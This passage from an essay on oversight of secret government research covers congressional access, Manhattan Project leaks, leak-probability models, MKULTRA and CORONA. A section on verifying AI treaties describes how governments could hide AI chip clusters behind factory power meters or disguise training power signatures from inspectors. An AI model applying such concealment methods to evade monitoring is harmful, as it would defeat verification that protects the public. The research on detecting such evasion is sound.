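Canada has a more promising rule. Its committee of parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the minister decides a review would do harm. The minister must give reasons, and the committee can go ahead once the operation has ended. This rule would suit secret research fairly well if long programmes had a set deadline for opening their files to the committee.

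### Who may talk to Congress

Committees cannot use their powers well if officials are not allowed to speak to them freely. On 15 October 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered staff to get approval from the Pentagon's legislative affairs office before any official contact with Congress. Their memorandum (Department of War, 2025) applies to the directors of defence agencies, including the head of DARPA. Reports that Congress requires by law must also go through the office.

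Hegseth and Feinberg wanted the department to give Congress a consistent message. They wrote that unauthorised contacts with Congress, "no matter how well-intentioned", could undermine the department's priorities. They exempted the inspector general and left in place the legal rights of whistleblowers and the comptroller's role as the main contact for the appropriations committees.

Hegseth and Feinberg gave the department's components 30 days to list every office that had issued "read-ons" to members of Congress, with details and dates. A read-on formally admits someone to a restricted programme. The list may just be routine record-keeping, since a department ought to know whom it has told. But it would also show political appointees which legislators know about which programmes, and which offices admitted them.

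Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clamps down on military interactions with Congress*, which first reported the memo, says the armed services and agencies had previously managed their own dealings with Congress. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, called the change a "pragmatic step" that would make answers more accurate and would not affect how or from whom Congress received information. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring prior approval for every contact.

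Members of both parties objected to the policy. George Whitesides, a Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Breaking Defense that "Congress decides who Congress will talk to". Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told CBS News that the policy raised serious questions about transparency and the timely flow of information. The Washington Times (2025), which spoke to 13 members of Reed's committee, reported that Republican lawmakers and retired officers also expected the policy to make oversight harder. The department has thousands of contacts with Congress and state officials each month, a former senior official said in a CNN report carried by KION, and approving them all in advance would be difficult. A congressional aide told Breaking Defense that staff drafting a bill sometimes need an answer within minutes.

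The memo called for a review of the department's dealings with Congress within 90 days, or by mid-January 2026. It is unclear whether the approval rule still applies in its original form, but the administration has since added other restrictions. In March 2026 Hegseth barred the department from supporting congressional visits to the Middle East without his approval, according to *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases* (Rogelberg, 2026). Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, later said the department had kept him out of an air base in Qatar, and Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, was reportedly turned away from a base too. These visits can affect technology. A former committee staff member told Rogelberg that one during the Iraq war led Congress to speed up production of vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs.

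In November 2026, as Democrats promised many investigations, the White House began requiring agency staff to get its approval before testifying to Congress (Caputo, *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress*, 2026). President Trump also ordered federal contractors to consult the administration about congressional inquiries and to withhold communications that the White House considers privileged (ABC News, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House*, 2026). Contractors that disobey could lose their contracts and future federal work (CBS News, *Trump's new executive order tells federal contractors to check with White House*, 2026). Companies carry out much of the department's secret research, so the order could cut Congress off from the people who know most about whether a programme is working.

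### Are the overseers captured, or too few?

Sceptics doubt that a few cleared legislators can stand in for the public even if officials cooperate. One worry is capture, in which overseers come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. Members often join defence committees because their districts depend on military bases or factories. They get most of their information about a secret programme from its managers, and no outsider can point out what the managers have omitted. Senator John McCain used to speak of a "military-congressional-industrial complex", and Collier notes that McCain thought it undermined Congress's oversight of defence purchases.

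The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that a committee that works in secret is hard to hold to account, so citizens cannot easily tell a vigilant committee from a compliant one. This also makes capture hard to prove or disprove. The Senate intelligence committee's votes against the spy satellite are evidence that overseers sometimes resist, but the public knows about them only because Rockefeller lost and chose to complain publicly.

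The evidence that the overseers are too few is stronger. Harrison found that the Pentagon and Congress typically oversee classified programmes less than open ones because access is limited. In July 2003, for example, just after officials briefed him on a secret surveillance programme, Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney. He said that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that he could not evaluate what he had heard because he could not consult his staff or any independent expert. The briefing reminded him of Total Information Awareness, but he could do little more than keep a sealed copy of the letter.

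The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to supervise officials. It can look for problems itself, like a police patrol, or wait for citizens and interest groups to raise the alarm. Legislators sensibly prefer to wait for alarms, which takes much less effort. But hardly anyone can raise an alarm about a programme that the public has never heard of, so secret work needs much more patrolling than open work, even though far fewer people are available to do it.

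Defenders of delegated oversight can reply that each additional person who knows a secret makes it a little harder to keep. They can add that the law includes the senior member of the minority party, who has a political motive to find fault. These are good reasons to keep the group fairly small, but not to deny its members expert help. A few cleared engineers and lawyers working for the committee would add little risk to a programme that already employs thousands of people.

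Malik and colleagues propose that overseers should also be able to question technical staff in closed session. They argue that an official can easily write a reassuring summary, but a group will find it much harder to keep a false story consistent through several rounds of questions. They know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight. The proposal would require engineers and contractors to be free to answer a committee's questions without first asking permission from the officials it is investigating.

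## Whether large secret programmes stay secret

Weak official oversight would matter less if large secret programmes soon became public anyway. A programme can be secret from one group and known to another, and people may know that it exists, or even what it costs, without knowing its purpose or how it works. The Navy's LINK PLUMERIA, for example, has a published cost but no published purpose. People who disagree about whether large programmes stay secret overlook these differences when they treat secrecy as all or nothing. Some are confident that such programmes soon become public, because thousands of workers cannot all keep quiet. Others point to the atomic bomb, which the United States built with a workforce the size of a city and revealed only by using it.

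### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, is the usual example of a well-kept secret. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), it employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944. Turnover was high, and at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, about a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month. Wellerstein therefore estimates that some 485,000 people, or about one American in 250, worked on the project during the war.

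Few of the Manhattan Project's workers knew what they were making. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that each group knew only its own part. At most a couple of thousand of the workers were at the laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb.

Even so, the Manhattan Project's official history records more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014). Most of these leaks seem to have been careless. In 1943 investigators heard that Protestant ministers in the South were preaching about the energy in uranium-235. They traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

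Newspapers mostly cooperated with voluntary censorship. In 1943, according to Gizmodo, the Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy, cyclotrons or a list of elements that included uranium and thorium. An attentive editor could have learned a good deal from the list.

The system failed badly at least once. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* ran a story about a guarded "mystery city" called Los Alamos by John Raper, who had been on holiday in New Mexico. He named J. Robert Oppenheimer as its head and repeated local rumours of huge explosions and a beam that could stop aircraft engines. Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, reports that Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. Censors stopped *Time* magazine from printing a related story. Germany and Japan seem to have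 learned nothing from the article, which Wellerstein attributes partly to luck.

Neither Germany nor Japan got a spy into the Manhattan Project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, a history from the US Department of Energy. But the Soviet Union learned in September 1941 that the British and Americans were discussing a bomb, almost a year before the US Army set up the project. At Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass each passed on information about the weapon without knowing that the others were doing so. The bomb that the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans had tested in 1945. Espionage probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months, according to the same history.

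The people guarding the Manhattan Project did not realise that its secrets had been lost. In *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, Aftergood (2014) found, from a page that the government had withheld by accident, that the project's internal history recorded a belief that prompt action had prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. Wellerstein (2015) notes in *Why spy?* that Groves's security forces read mail and listened to telephone calls but did not catch a single spy at Los Alamos. The role of a fourth spy there, the army technician Oscar Seborer, became known only in 2019, according to Gibson (2025) in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*. An official's assurance that a programme is secure is therefore rather weak evidence of its security.

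### What Congress knew

At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led the government's wartime science, told President Franklin Roosevelt that building an atomic bomb would cost about $400 million. He warned that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011), in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget*, adds that Bush doubted that any such committee would see the bomb as more than science fiction. Secrecy thus protected the project from sceptical legislators as well as from Germany. Roosevelt approved $500 million in late December, according to OSTI.

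At first the Army funded the project with money that Congress had already given the War Department. Monthly figures from an official history, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's article on the workforce, add up to about $430 million by the end of January 1944, a fifth of what the project would spend by the end of 1946. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, did not brief House leaders until February 1944, and he briefed Senate leaders in June.

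Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, names seven legislators who knew about the Manhattan Project, three in the House and four in the Senate. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* puts the number at eight. The Speaker of the House, Sam Rayburn, was to be told in advance where the Army would hide its requests in the spending bill, under headings such as "Expediting Production". He and two colleagues would then tell a few members of the Appropriations Committee not to question those items. Statecraft reports that in 1944 Congress authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause without realising that it was paying for a bomb.

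Pry objects to the common belief that Congress played no part, and the leaders' consent does distinguish the project from one the executive hid from everybody. But by Groves's account the House leaders approved "without reservation" after a briefing from the people who wanted the money. They then steered their colleagues away from the subject, so they were helping to keep the secret more than overseeing the work.

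Patterson (1945), in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, shows how much the other members of Congress could find out. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, warned Stimson on 25 February 1945 of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress. Members had inevitably heard about the project from constituents, since it employed 120,000 people, and there were rumours of great waste. The War Department had already refused to let a committee under Senator Harry Truman visit Hanford. Two weeks before writing, Patterson had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the members did not object to giving the project more money.

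Congressman Albert Engel thought it his duty to find out what the money was for, and threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told him that he himself did not know what the project was, only that highly qualified people backed it. He then advised Stimson to show Engel the rough cost of land, housing and roads, which Patterson believed would satisfy him "for the time being". Engel might have used these figures to spot an overpriced road, but they could not have helped him judge whether the United States should build an atomic bomb.

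Soviet intelligence had by then known about the bomb for more than three years. A few legislators knew the project's purpose, and many more knew that something very large was going on, so *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay about artificial intelligence, slightly overstates the case when it concludes that the project's leaders kept their secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Strict access rules may still exclude legislators more reliably than spies, for a reason that would apply to other programmes. A foreign intelligence service needs only one insider who is willing to break the rules, and it can approach hundreds, whereas a legislator has to wait for officials who obey the rules to authorise a briefing.

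How far this generalises depends on the rival. The Soviet Union could draw on many Americans and Britons who sympathised with communism, and most of its atomic spies volunteered. Germany also tried to build a spy network in the United States but got only rumours.

### How secrets get out

A large programme leaves traces even if nobody who works on it talks. Engel noticed the spending. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, as Pry recounts, the government gave more than 1,000 residents three weeks to leave and built a town on their farmland for 75,000 workers and their families, which neighbours would have found hard to miss. Supplies also leave traces. Copper was scarce in wartime, so the project borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury to wind the magnets that separated uranium.

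Tests are the hardest part of a secret weapons programme to hide. When the first atomic bomb test lit up the sky over New Mexico in July 1945, the US Army announced that an ammunition store had exploded. The Soviet Union did not announce its own first test in 1949, but an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from it within days. Lasers and software may never need a test that outsiders can detect, so watching for tests is much less useful for discovering those programmes.

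A lack of published research can also be a clue to a secret programme. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. During the war he served in an aviation regiment, which took him to Voronezh, where he used the university library, according to Scientific Russia. He searched the journals for new work on fission and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years, according to Linda Hall Library. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet programme.

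Missing papers are normally ambiguous evidence of secrecy, because scientists also stop publishing on a subject when they lose interest or run out of money. Flyorov could rule out these explanations because fission had been one of the most exciting subjects in physics, and researchers in several countries would hardly have abandoned it at the same time. The silence also stood out because scientists of the time found secrecy abhorrent, even those who worried most about the consequences of their discoveries (Physics Today, 1976).

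Flyorov's reasoning was impressive, but Soviet spies had reported on the bomb seven months before his letter. He could infer from the missing journal articles only that a programme probably existed, not how the bomb would work or how far the Americans had got. The Soviet Union needed Fuchs to learn those details.

### Can anyone calculate the chance of a leak?

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the Moon landings, which would have required a great many people to keep quiet. If the number of people who know the secret stays constant, his formula for the chance that it comes out within *t* years is:

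L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

*N* is the number of people who know, and *p* is the chance that each of them will expose the secret in a given year. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is (1 − p)^N, so the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret. Grimes treats that as the yearly rate of exposure. The rest of the formula gives the chance of at least one exposure in *t* years.

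He estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory. The lowest estimate, from PRISM, was 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four exposures a year for every million people who know the secret. He used it as the best case for the people keeping the secret.

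At the lowest rate, a programme of 1,000 people has a yearly chance of exposure of 1 − (1 − 0.00000409)^1,000, or about 0.0041. Multiplying by ten for a ten-year programme gives 0.041, so the chance of exposure over the whole period is 1 − e^(−0.041), or about 4 per cent. For 125,000 people, roughly the Manhattan Project at its peak size, the yearly chance is 0.40. Over three years, the same calculation gives 1 − e^(−1.20), or about 70 per cent.

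The FBI case implies a rate about 60 times higher, 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, and the choice between the two rates matters enormously for the smaller programme:

| Programme | Chance of exposure at the PRISM rate | At the FBI rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 10 years | 4% | 89% |
| 125,000 people for 3 years | 70% | 95% |

Critics soon objected that Grimes had fitted the model only to secrets that had been exposed. If many other secrets have been kept, the true rate of exposure could be far lower, and nobody can count them. Some will never come out, because officials can destroy the evidence, as the CIA did in 1973 with most of its files on the MKULTRA drug experiments.

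Grimes also had to guess how many people knew each secret. For PRISM he used the NSA's whole workforce of about 30,000, although far fewer can have known about the programme, which makes the rate too low. The two errors bias the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is. The Tuskegee study is also an odd choice because its researchers published their results in medical journals for decades.

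The model also gives everyone the same chance of exposing the secret, whether they design the bomb or pour concrete. The rate in square brackets can never exceed one a year, so even a million people who were likely to talk would have a 5 per cent chance of keeping a secret for three years.

A further problem is deciding what counts as a leak. If 125,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project for three years, its 1,500 recorded cases come to about four a year for every thousand people, roughly a thousand times the PRISM rate. Yet the public did not learn of the bomb until August 1945. Most leaks reach somebody who does not understand them or does not care, and the most damaging ones went to Moscow, which kept them secret. Grimes was modelling public exposure, so Fuchs would not count. The formula is a useful reminder that the number of people and the length of time matter, but it cannot give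 a trustworthy probability for any particular programme.

### Leaks as a check on government

Rahul Sagar's *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) is about deliberate disclosures. Besides doubting committees that work in secret, he argues that official overseers depend on the executive to tell them what it is doing. An insider avoids this problem because she already has the information and can give it to the press without the executive's consent.

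The phone-records case supports him. In early 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a different surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that it affected them. A few months later Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order for the telephone records of millions of Americans. The order allowed other plaintiffs to show that the government had collected their records, so the courts could hear their case. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

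Sagar nevertheless finds this check troubling. An unelected leaker overrides the decision of elected officials. She may have a grudge or a partisan motive, and she may misjudge the danger. Journalists, also unelected, decide what to print without knowing everything the government knows. He thinks a leaker should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, avoid disproportionate harm to security, disclose no more than necessary and be willing to give her name so that others can judge her motives. But insiders who give their names risk losing their careers or going to prison, so most leak anonymously and the public cannot judge their motives. Sagar sees no satisfactory solution, and it is hard to think of one.

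Protected internal channels are supposed to make such leaks unnecessary by letting someone outside the agency hear a complaint while the secret stays among people with clearance. Under a 1998 law, an American intelligence employee or contractor can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees.

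These channels are much safer for national security than going to a newspaper, but they have two weaknesses. A difference of opinion about public policy does not legally count as an urgent concern, so the channels would not help an engineer who thinks a lawful weapon is a terrible idea. Complaints also have to pass through the executive. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received it only after the dispute had become public.

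The Manhattan Project had no such law, and scientists who objected had to rely on the chain of command. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman, by then president, not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused published terms of surrender. They sent it through official channels, and Groves held on to it until 1 August. Truman almost certainly did not see it before the bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. A leak to the press would have reached him faster, but it would also have revealed the bomb to Japan.

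### Finding hidden AI projects

Researchers have recently studied whether a country could secretly break a future agreement to limit the training of powerful AI systems, though such secret programmes may not exist yet. Advanced AI needs many specialised chips, which use a lot of electricity, so researchers have mostly looked at ways to detect the chips and the power use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts. A government might keep that demand off the public grid by using reactors like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Hiding it is also getting easier because the work chips do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing would need only about 32 megawatts after three years. The paper therefore recommends combining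 power analysis with other methods, including spies, careless leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff.

Another approach is to count chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and that much of the rest probably can be too. That leaves about a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place would need about 1,300 megawatts, so the power supply would probably reveal a cluster long before it reached that size. The same study describes a site of 100,000 H100-equivalents as difficult to conceal but does not rule out a hidden one.

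A careful cheat would split the chips into groups and put each group behind the electricity meter of a factory or other large user. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calculates that a group of 2,000 chips draws 3.3 megawatts. Leaving out data centres and cryptocurrency mines, which owners would have to declare under a treaty, it estimates that fewer than a thousand American sites are large enough for this to be less than a fifth of their load. Inspectors could plausibly visit a good part of these sites. The cheat could hide smaller groups in many more places, but would need more of them, and each extra site is another that an inspector might pick.

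Inspectors can deter cheating without finding every site. According to the study, a rational government cheats only if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is less than the chance of escaping, multiplied by the gain. If the penalty is nine times the gain, a 10 per cent chance of detection is enough to remove the incentive. This assumes that the government estimates its chances correctly, which Groves's security staff failed to do.

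*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) proposes a method for using power draw to infer what a known data centre is doing. Training a model repeats the same cycle of calculations many times, which gives the power draw a rhythm that the detector follows as it drifts. The researchers had no real measurements and tested the method on simulated ones. They also consider how an operator could disguise the rhythm and which other kinds of work might produce a similar one.

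All these methods are better at detecting computing than at revealing its purpose. A government could train a secret military model in a publicly known data centre, and even a perfect meter would show an inspector only that some model was being trained. Outsiders would probably need someone to tell them what it was for. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that AI systems will do more of the research themselves, so that fewer people need to know about it. At Grimes's lowest rate, a programme of 100 people would have a 0.4 per cent chance of exposure in ten years. That figure is no more reliable than his others, but a programme that small would also have few people who could complain to an inspector general or go to the press.

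## Whether secrecy produces better or worse technology

A government that succeeds in keeping a research programme secret may still get worse technology as a result, which matters even to officials who care nothing for democratic theory. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that in a long rivalry the more open country will pull ahead. More recently, two political scientists have argued that some important inventions, including the spy satellite, depended on researchers being able to hide their early work from their own superiors.

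### The weapon of openness

In "The Weapon of Openness", an essay for the Foresight Institute, Kantrowitz (1989) thought that in a long peacetime contest over military technology, a country would gain more from its own openness than a rival would, even though the rival could read whatever it published. He defined openness as public access to the information people need to make public decisions. The title is a phrase from the physicist Niels Bohr. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy and surprise are essential in war, and he did not object to hiding the positions of submarines.

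His argument has five steps:

1. Technology advances by trial and the elimination of error, which is how the philosopher Karl Popper described progress in science.
2. Outsiders contribute many of the new ideas and find many of the errors.
3. Secrecy keeps outsiders away, so it slows down both processes.
4. Secrecy also lets people hide waste and self-dealing, and these habits spread through an organisation over time.
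5. In a long rivalry, the open country therefore gains more than it loses.

The second and third steps depend on how people in a hierarchy treat unwelcome news. A junior engineer with a strange idea usually has to win support outside her organisation before her superiors will listen, which secrecy prevents. Kantrowitz also distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" ones, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. Opponents of a cherished error in open science attack it in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project the dispute becomes a political battle in scientific language, and the stronger side wins. He expected the most damage when a project attempts a large advance, because a small improvement to a familiar weapon needs little new knowledge.

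For the fourth step, he cited President Reagan's 1982 order on classification, which, like the current one, barred officials from using secrecy to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency or to prevent embarrassment. He read these prohibited uses as a guide to what secrecy is useful for. People see colleagues abuse secrecy without consequences and do the same.

Kantrowitz conceded that secrecy can work well for a short period, because corruption takes time to spread. The scientific organisations that the United States created at the start of the Second World War recruited people who would not tolerate such corruption. He was convinced that the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old, well-developed secrecy system. The success of the Manhattan Project is therefore consistent with his theory.

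His fairly modest remedy was for the government to fund open research alongside its secret programmes but "uncoupled" from them, so that the open researchers had no secrets to reveal. Reagan's planned missile defence, for example, would have had to distinguish real warheads from decoys. The government could keep the design of each decoy secret while academics published research on the underlying physics, and the public could then judge whether the defence was likely to work.

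Admiral Bobby Inman, a former director of the NSA, had objected that a handful of mathematicians publishing openly on cryptography might show other countries that their codes were weak. Kantrowitz used this objection to support his own case. If Inman was right, he replied, a small open group could find what large secret agencies abroad had missed, and the NSA might be missing things too. The reply is clever but not decisive, because Inman could consistently believe that the NSA was better than its foreign counterparts.

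### How strong the evidence is

Kantrowitz's evidence is thin. He observed that technology developed fastest in the open societies of Western Europe and America during the industrial revolution, but those societies differed from others in many ways besides openness. He also wrote that secret peacetime projects have a very bad record of rejecting imaginative ideas, but he did not name the projects. He warned that researchers like him are biased towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing, and he admitted in an interview for Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness* that he still needed to study the history of secrecy.

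A comparison with the Soviet Union gives some support to the view that secrecy produces worse technology. May argues in *Balancing National Security Concerns with Scientific Openness* that the United States ran by far the most open defence research in the world and still drew further ahead. The Soviet Union spent heavily on defence and spying, but barriers between its laboratories, design bureaus and ministries kept it from using its best ideas. Ufimtsev's theory of radar scattering, which the Soviet military ignored and American engineers used, fits this account well. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy, because the Soviet Union also had a poorer economy and a harsher government, and both countries did a great deal of classified work.

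Critics can also choose examples that support their side. The NSA probably knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, years before academics published it. The NSA, DARPA and the large defence contractors have all done secret work for decades, and they were not obviously worse at it in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Kantrowitz's case against long-term secrecy, however, depends on the harm growing over time. If the harm is constant instead, a government could sensibly keep its research secret for as long as the benefits were larger. Nobody has shown which is true, and rising budgets could have masked a decline in how well these organisations worked.

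Many private companies develop excellent products in secret, which is another difficulty for Kantrowitz's argument. He could answer that customers eventually find out whether a product works, whereas a weapon may go decades without being tested in war. His worry was about activities that escape both public scrutiny and the market.

He gives good reasons to think secrecy has drawbacks that officials tend to overlook. He does not show that these drawbacks usually outweigh the benefits, and a country needs to know whether they do when deciding how much research to classify.

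### When publication is itself the danger

Kantrowitz imagined two rivals who both had laboratories and could learn from open research. His reasoning is much weaker when a reader cannot do research but can follow instructions. A government that published a method for making a disease more contagious might get useful criticism from biologists, but it would also help any terrorist group with a competent technician, and it could never take the method back. Even a warning can be harmful. Al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them.

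Ordinary weapons raise a milder form of the problem. *Secret weapons & cyberwar* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012) notes that secrecy makes a weapon more effective by preventing an enemy from developing countermeasures. Kantrowitz accepted this argument for decoys. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* finds that greater openness looks mostly beneficial in the short term but has complex strategic effects later.

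One response is targeted disclosure, giving information to the people who will use it well and withholding it from those who will not. This often leads to ordinary publication, because there is little reason to hide a result that dangerous people could not use or already know. Publication may also be best if there is no narrower way to reach the people who need the result. In other cases a researcher would tell only some people, as when someone who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer and waits for a fix before publishing.

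This is a better policy than publishing everything or hiding everything, but it has drawbacks. While the manufacturer works on the repair, other users cannot protect themselves, and criminals may find the flaw on their own. An official also has to decide who can be trusted with the information, and could easily leave out a competent critic and would have no way to know in advance which stranger might have an unexpected idea.

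### Why a manager may choose not to know

In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) ask how American security agencies have produced radical inventions even though they often discourage sharing ideas. Most research on organisations finds that people innovate more when they share ideas freely with colleagues. Joseph and Poznansky distinguish external secrecy, which keeps information from foreigners and the public, from internal secrecy, which keeps it from colleagues, overseers and superiors. Agencies practise internal secrecy partly because a spy or leaker can reveal only what he has seen.

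Their explanation is a game between a researcher and a manager:

1. The researcher has an idea for a device. Neither of them knows whether it would help the country or harm it.
2. A pilot study would improve the device and provide evidence about its value. But the pilot has a political cost, because it may look wasteful, reckless or immoral.
3. In an open agency the researcher must ask the manager to authorise the pilot. In a secret one she can also run it without telling him.
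4. If the results are good enough, the manager approves the device. Deploying it has a political cost of its own.
5. Whoever authorises a step bears its full cost. The other person bears only a fraction of it, *x*, for working in the same place.

Let λ be the chance that the pilot's results will persuade the manager, *B* the expected benefit of a device that persuades him, *k* the cost of the pilot and *c* the cost of deployment. Suppose the two people have identical costs and that nobody would deploy the device untested. If the researcher asks for permission, the manager will refuse when

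λ(B − c) < k

The researcher will run the pilot secretly when

λ(B − xc) > k

The two conditions differ only because the researcher expects to bear only a fraction of the deployment cost. Suppose λ = 0.2, *B* = 10, *c* = 4, *x* = 0.25 and *k* = 1.5. The manager expects 0.2 × (10 − 4) = 1.2 from the pilot, which is less than its cost of 1.5, so he rejects it. The researcher expects 0.2 × (10 − 1) = 1.8, so she goes ahead. She pays for the pilot and, if it works, passes most of the deployment cost to him.

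Suppose the manager can find out exactly what she is doing, at no cost. He does better by not looking, even though he suspects that she is doing something he would have to forbid. Once he knows about the pilot, he is responsible for it. Letting it continue would be worth 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 to him, so he would stop it and get nothing. If he doesn't look, he bears only a quarter of the pilot's cost and can expect 1.2 − 0.375 = 0.825. In most models of this kind, he would always look, because she hides only what he would forbid.

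Joseph and Poznansky extend this reasoning to Congress. Legislators also want the inventions, and they fear that stricter reporting would expose secrets to foreign spies, so they may knowingly leave some room for abuse.

In the model, agencies reject a larger share of ideas after secret pilots than after open ones, and the ideas that survive are sometimes radical. Its managers avoid asking about work they suspect is controversial, and shut down the parts they discover. Because only the researcher sees the results, a manager needs someone who will report them honestly. The best choice is an "unscrupulous patriot", who has few qualms about how the research is done but cares deeply about whether the finished device would harm the country. Such a researcher should therefore abandon the idea if the pilot fails.

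The model includes only the costs that the two officials expect to suffer. Harm to someone in an experiment counts only if it troubles the officials or they expect to be punished for it, so a secret pilot can benefit them both even if it is terrible for everybody else. The benefit also comes from letting researchers try things without a superior's approval, which an agency could do without secrecy by giving them a small budget for unlikely ideas and promising not to punish failure. That would remove the need to hide pilots that merely look wasteful, though not those that are immoral.

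### MKULTRA

Joseph and Poznansky's first case is MKULTRA, one of the worst abuses in the history of American research. In the early 1950s officials believed that the Soviet Union and China had mastered mind control. In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, authorised the chemist Sidney Gottlieb to set up MKULTRA to develop drugs and other means of controlling behaviour. Dulles set aside $300,000 for it outside the normal financial controls. The National Security Archive (2024) counts 149 subprojects, many at well-regarded universities, with subjects who included prisoners and juvenile detainees. The CIA and its collaborators also gave people LSD in safe houses without telling them and watched what happened.

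In 1953 Frank Olson, an Army scientist, fell to his death from a New York hotel ten days after Gottlieb and his staff had put LSD in his drink. The official verdict was suicide, which his family and others have questioned. Dulles criticised Gottlieb's "poor judgment" in a letter that was not a formal reprimand, and the experiments continued.

Ten years later the CIA's inspector general examined the programme. According to the CIA's *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA*, only two people knew all about it, and they had written down little of what they knew. The inspectors could not follow their usual procedures because so many records were missing. Outside specialists did not know that the CIA was paying for parallel work in their fields, so they had little chance of correcting one another. The inspector general recommended ending covert tests on unwitting people in the United States. He also credited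 the programme with "major accomplishments", but the poor records make that claim hard to assess. A list of findings in the US Senate's *Human Drug Testing by the CIA* (1977) includes the judgement that most of the research "led nowhere".

Part of the story fits the model well. Dulles kept away from the details, and he chose a man who seems to have been both patriotic and unscrupulous. But under the model, a manager who learns of controversial work is supposed to stop it, and Dulles knew after Olson's death that Gottlieb's staff had drugged a man without his knowledge. The inspector general dates the programme of covert tests on unwitting citizens to 1955, two years after that death. Gottlieb took nearly a decade to conclude that the drugs were too unpredictable to be useful.

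Gottlieb never explained why he hid the worst experiments from his superiors, so Joseph and Poznansky have to infer his reasons from the circumstances. Most of the files were destroyed in 1973, which makes the inference harder to check. MKULTRA shows that internal secrecy can protect both abuse and bad science for years. But a search for mind control might well have failed without secrecy too, so the case cannot show how secrecy affects research in general.

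### CORONA

The second case is a success. In the mid-1950s an Air Force team wanted to build a reconnaissance satellite. The project was classified, but the team could not hide its work from its superiors, and Congress received and approved the details. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, refused to begin serious development and ruled that nobody should build even a mock-up without his approval, because he preferred low-risk technology, the administration wanted to cut inessential defence spending, and President Eisenhower was promoting the peaceful use of space.

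The team's supporters then devised a plan called Second Story. The Air Force would announce that it had cancelled the satellite, and the CIA would secretly restart it. Eisenhower approved what became CORONA, apparently in a handwritten note on the back of an envelope. Harrison notes that the satellites produced valuable images from 1960 to 1972.

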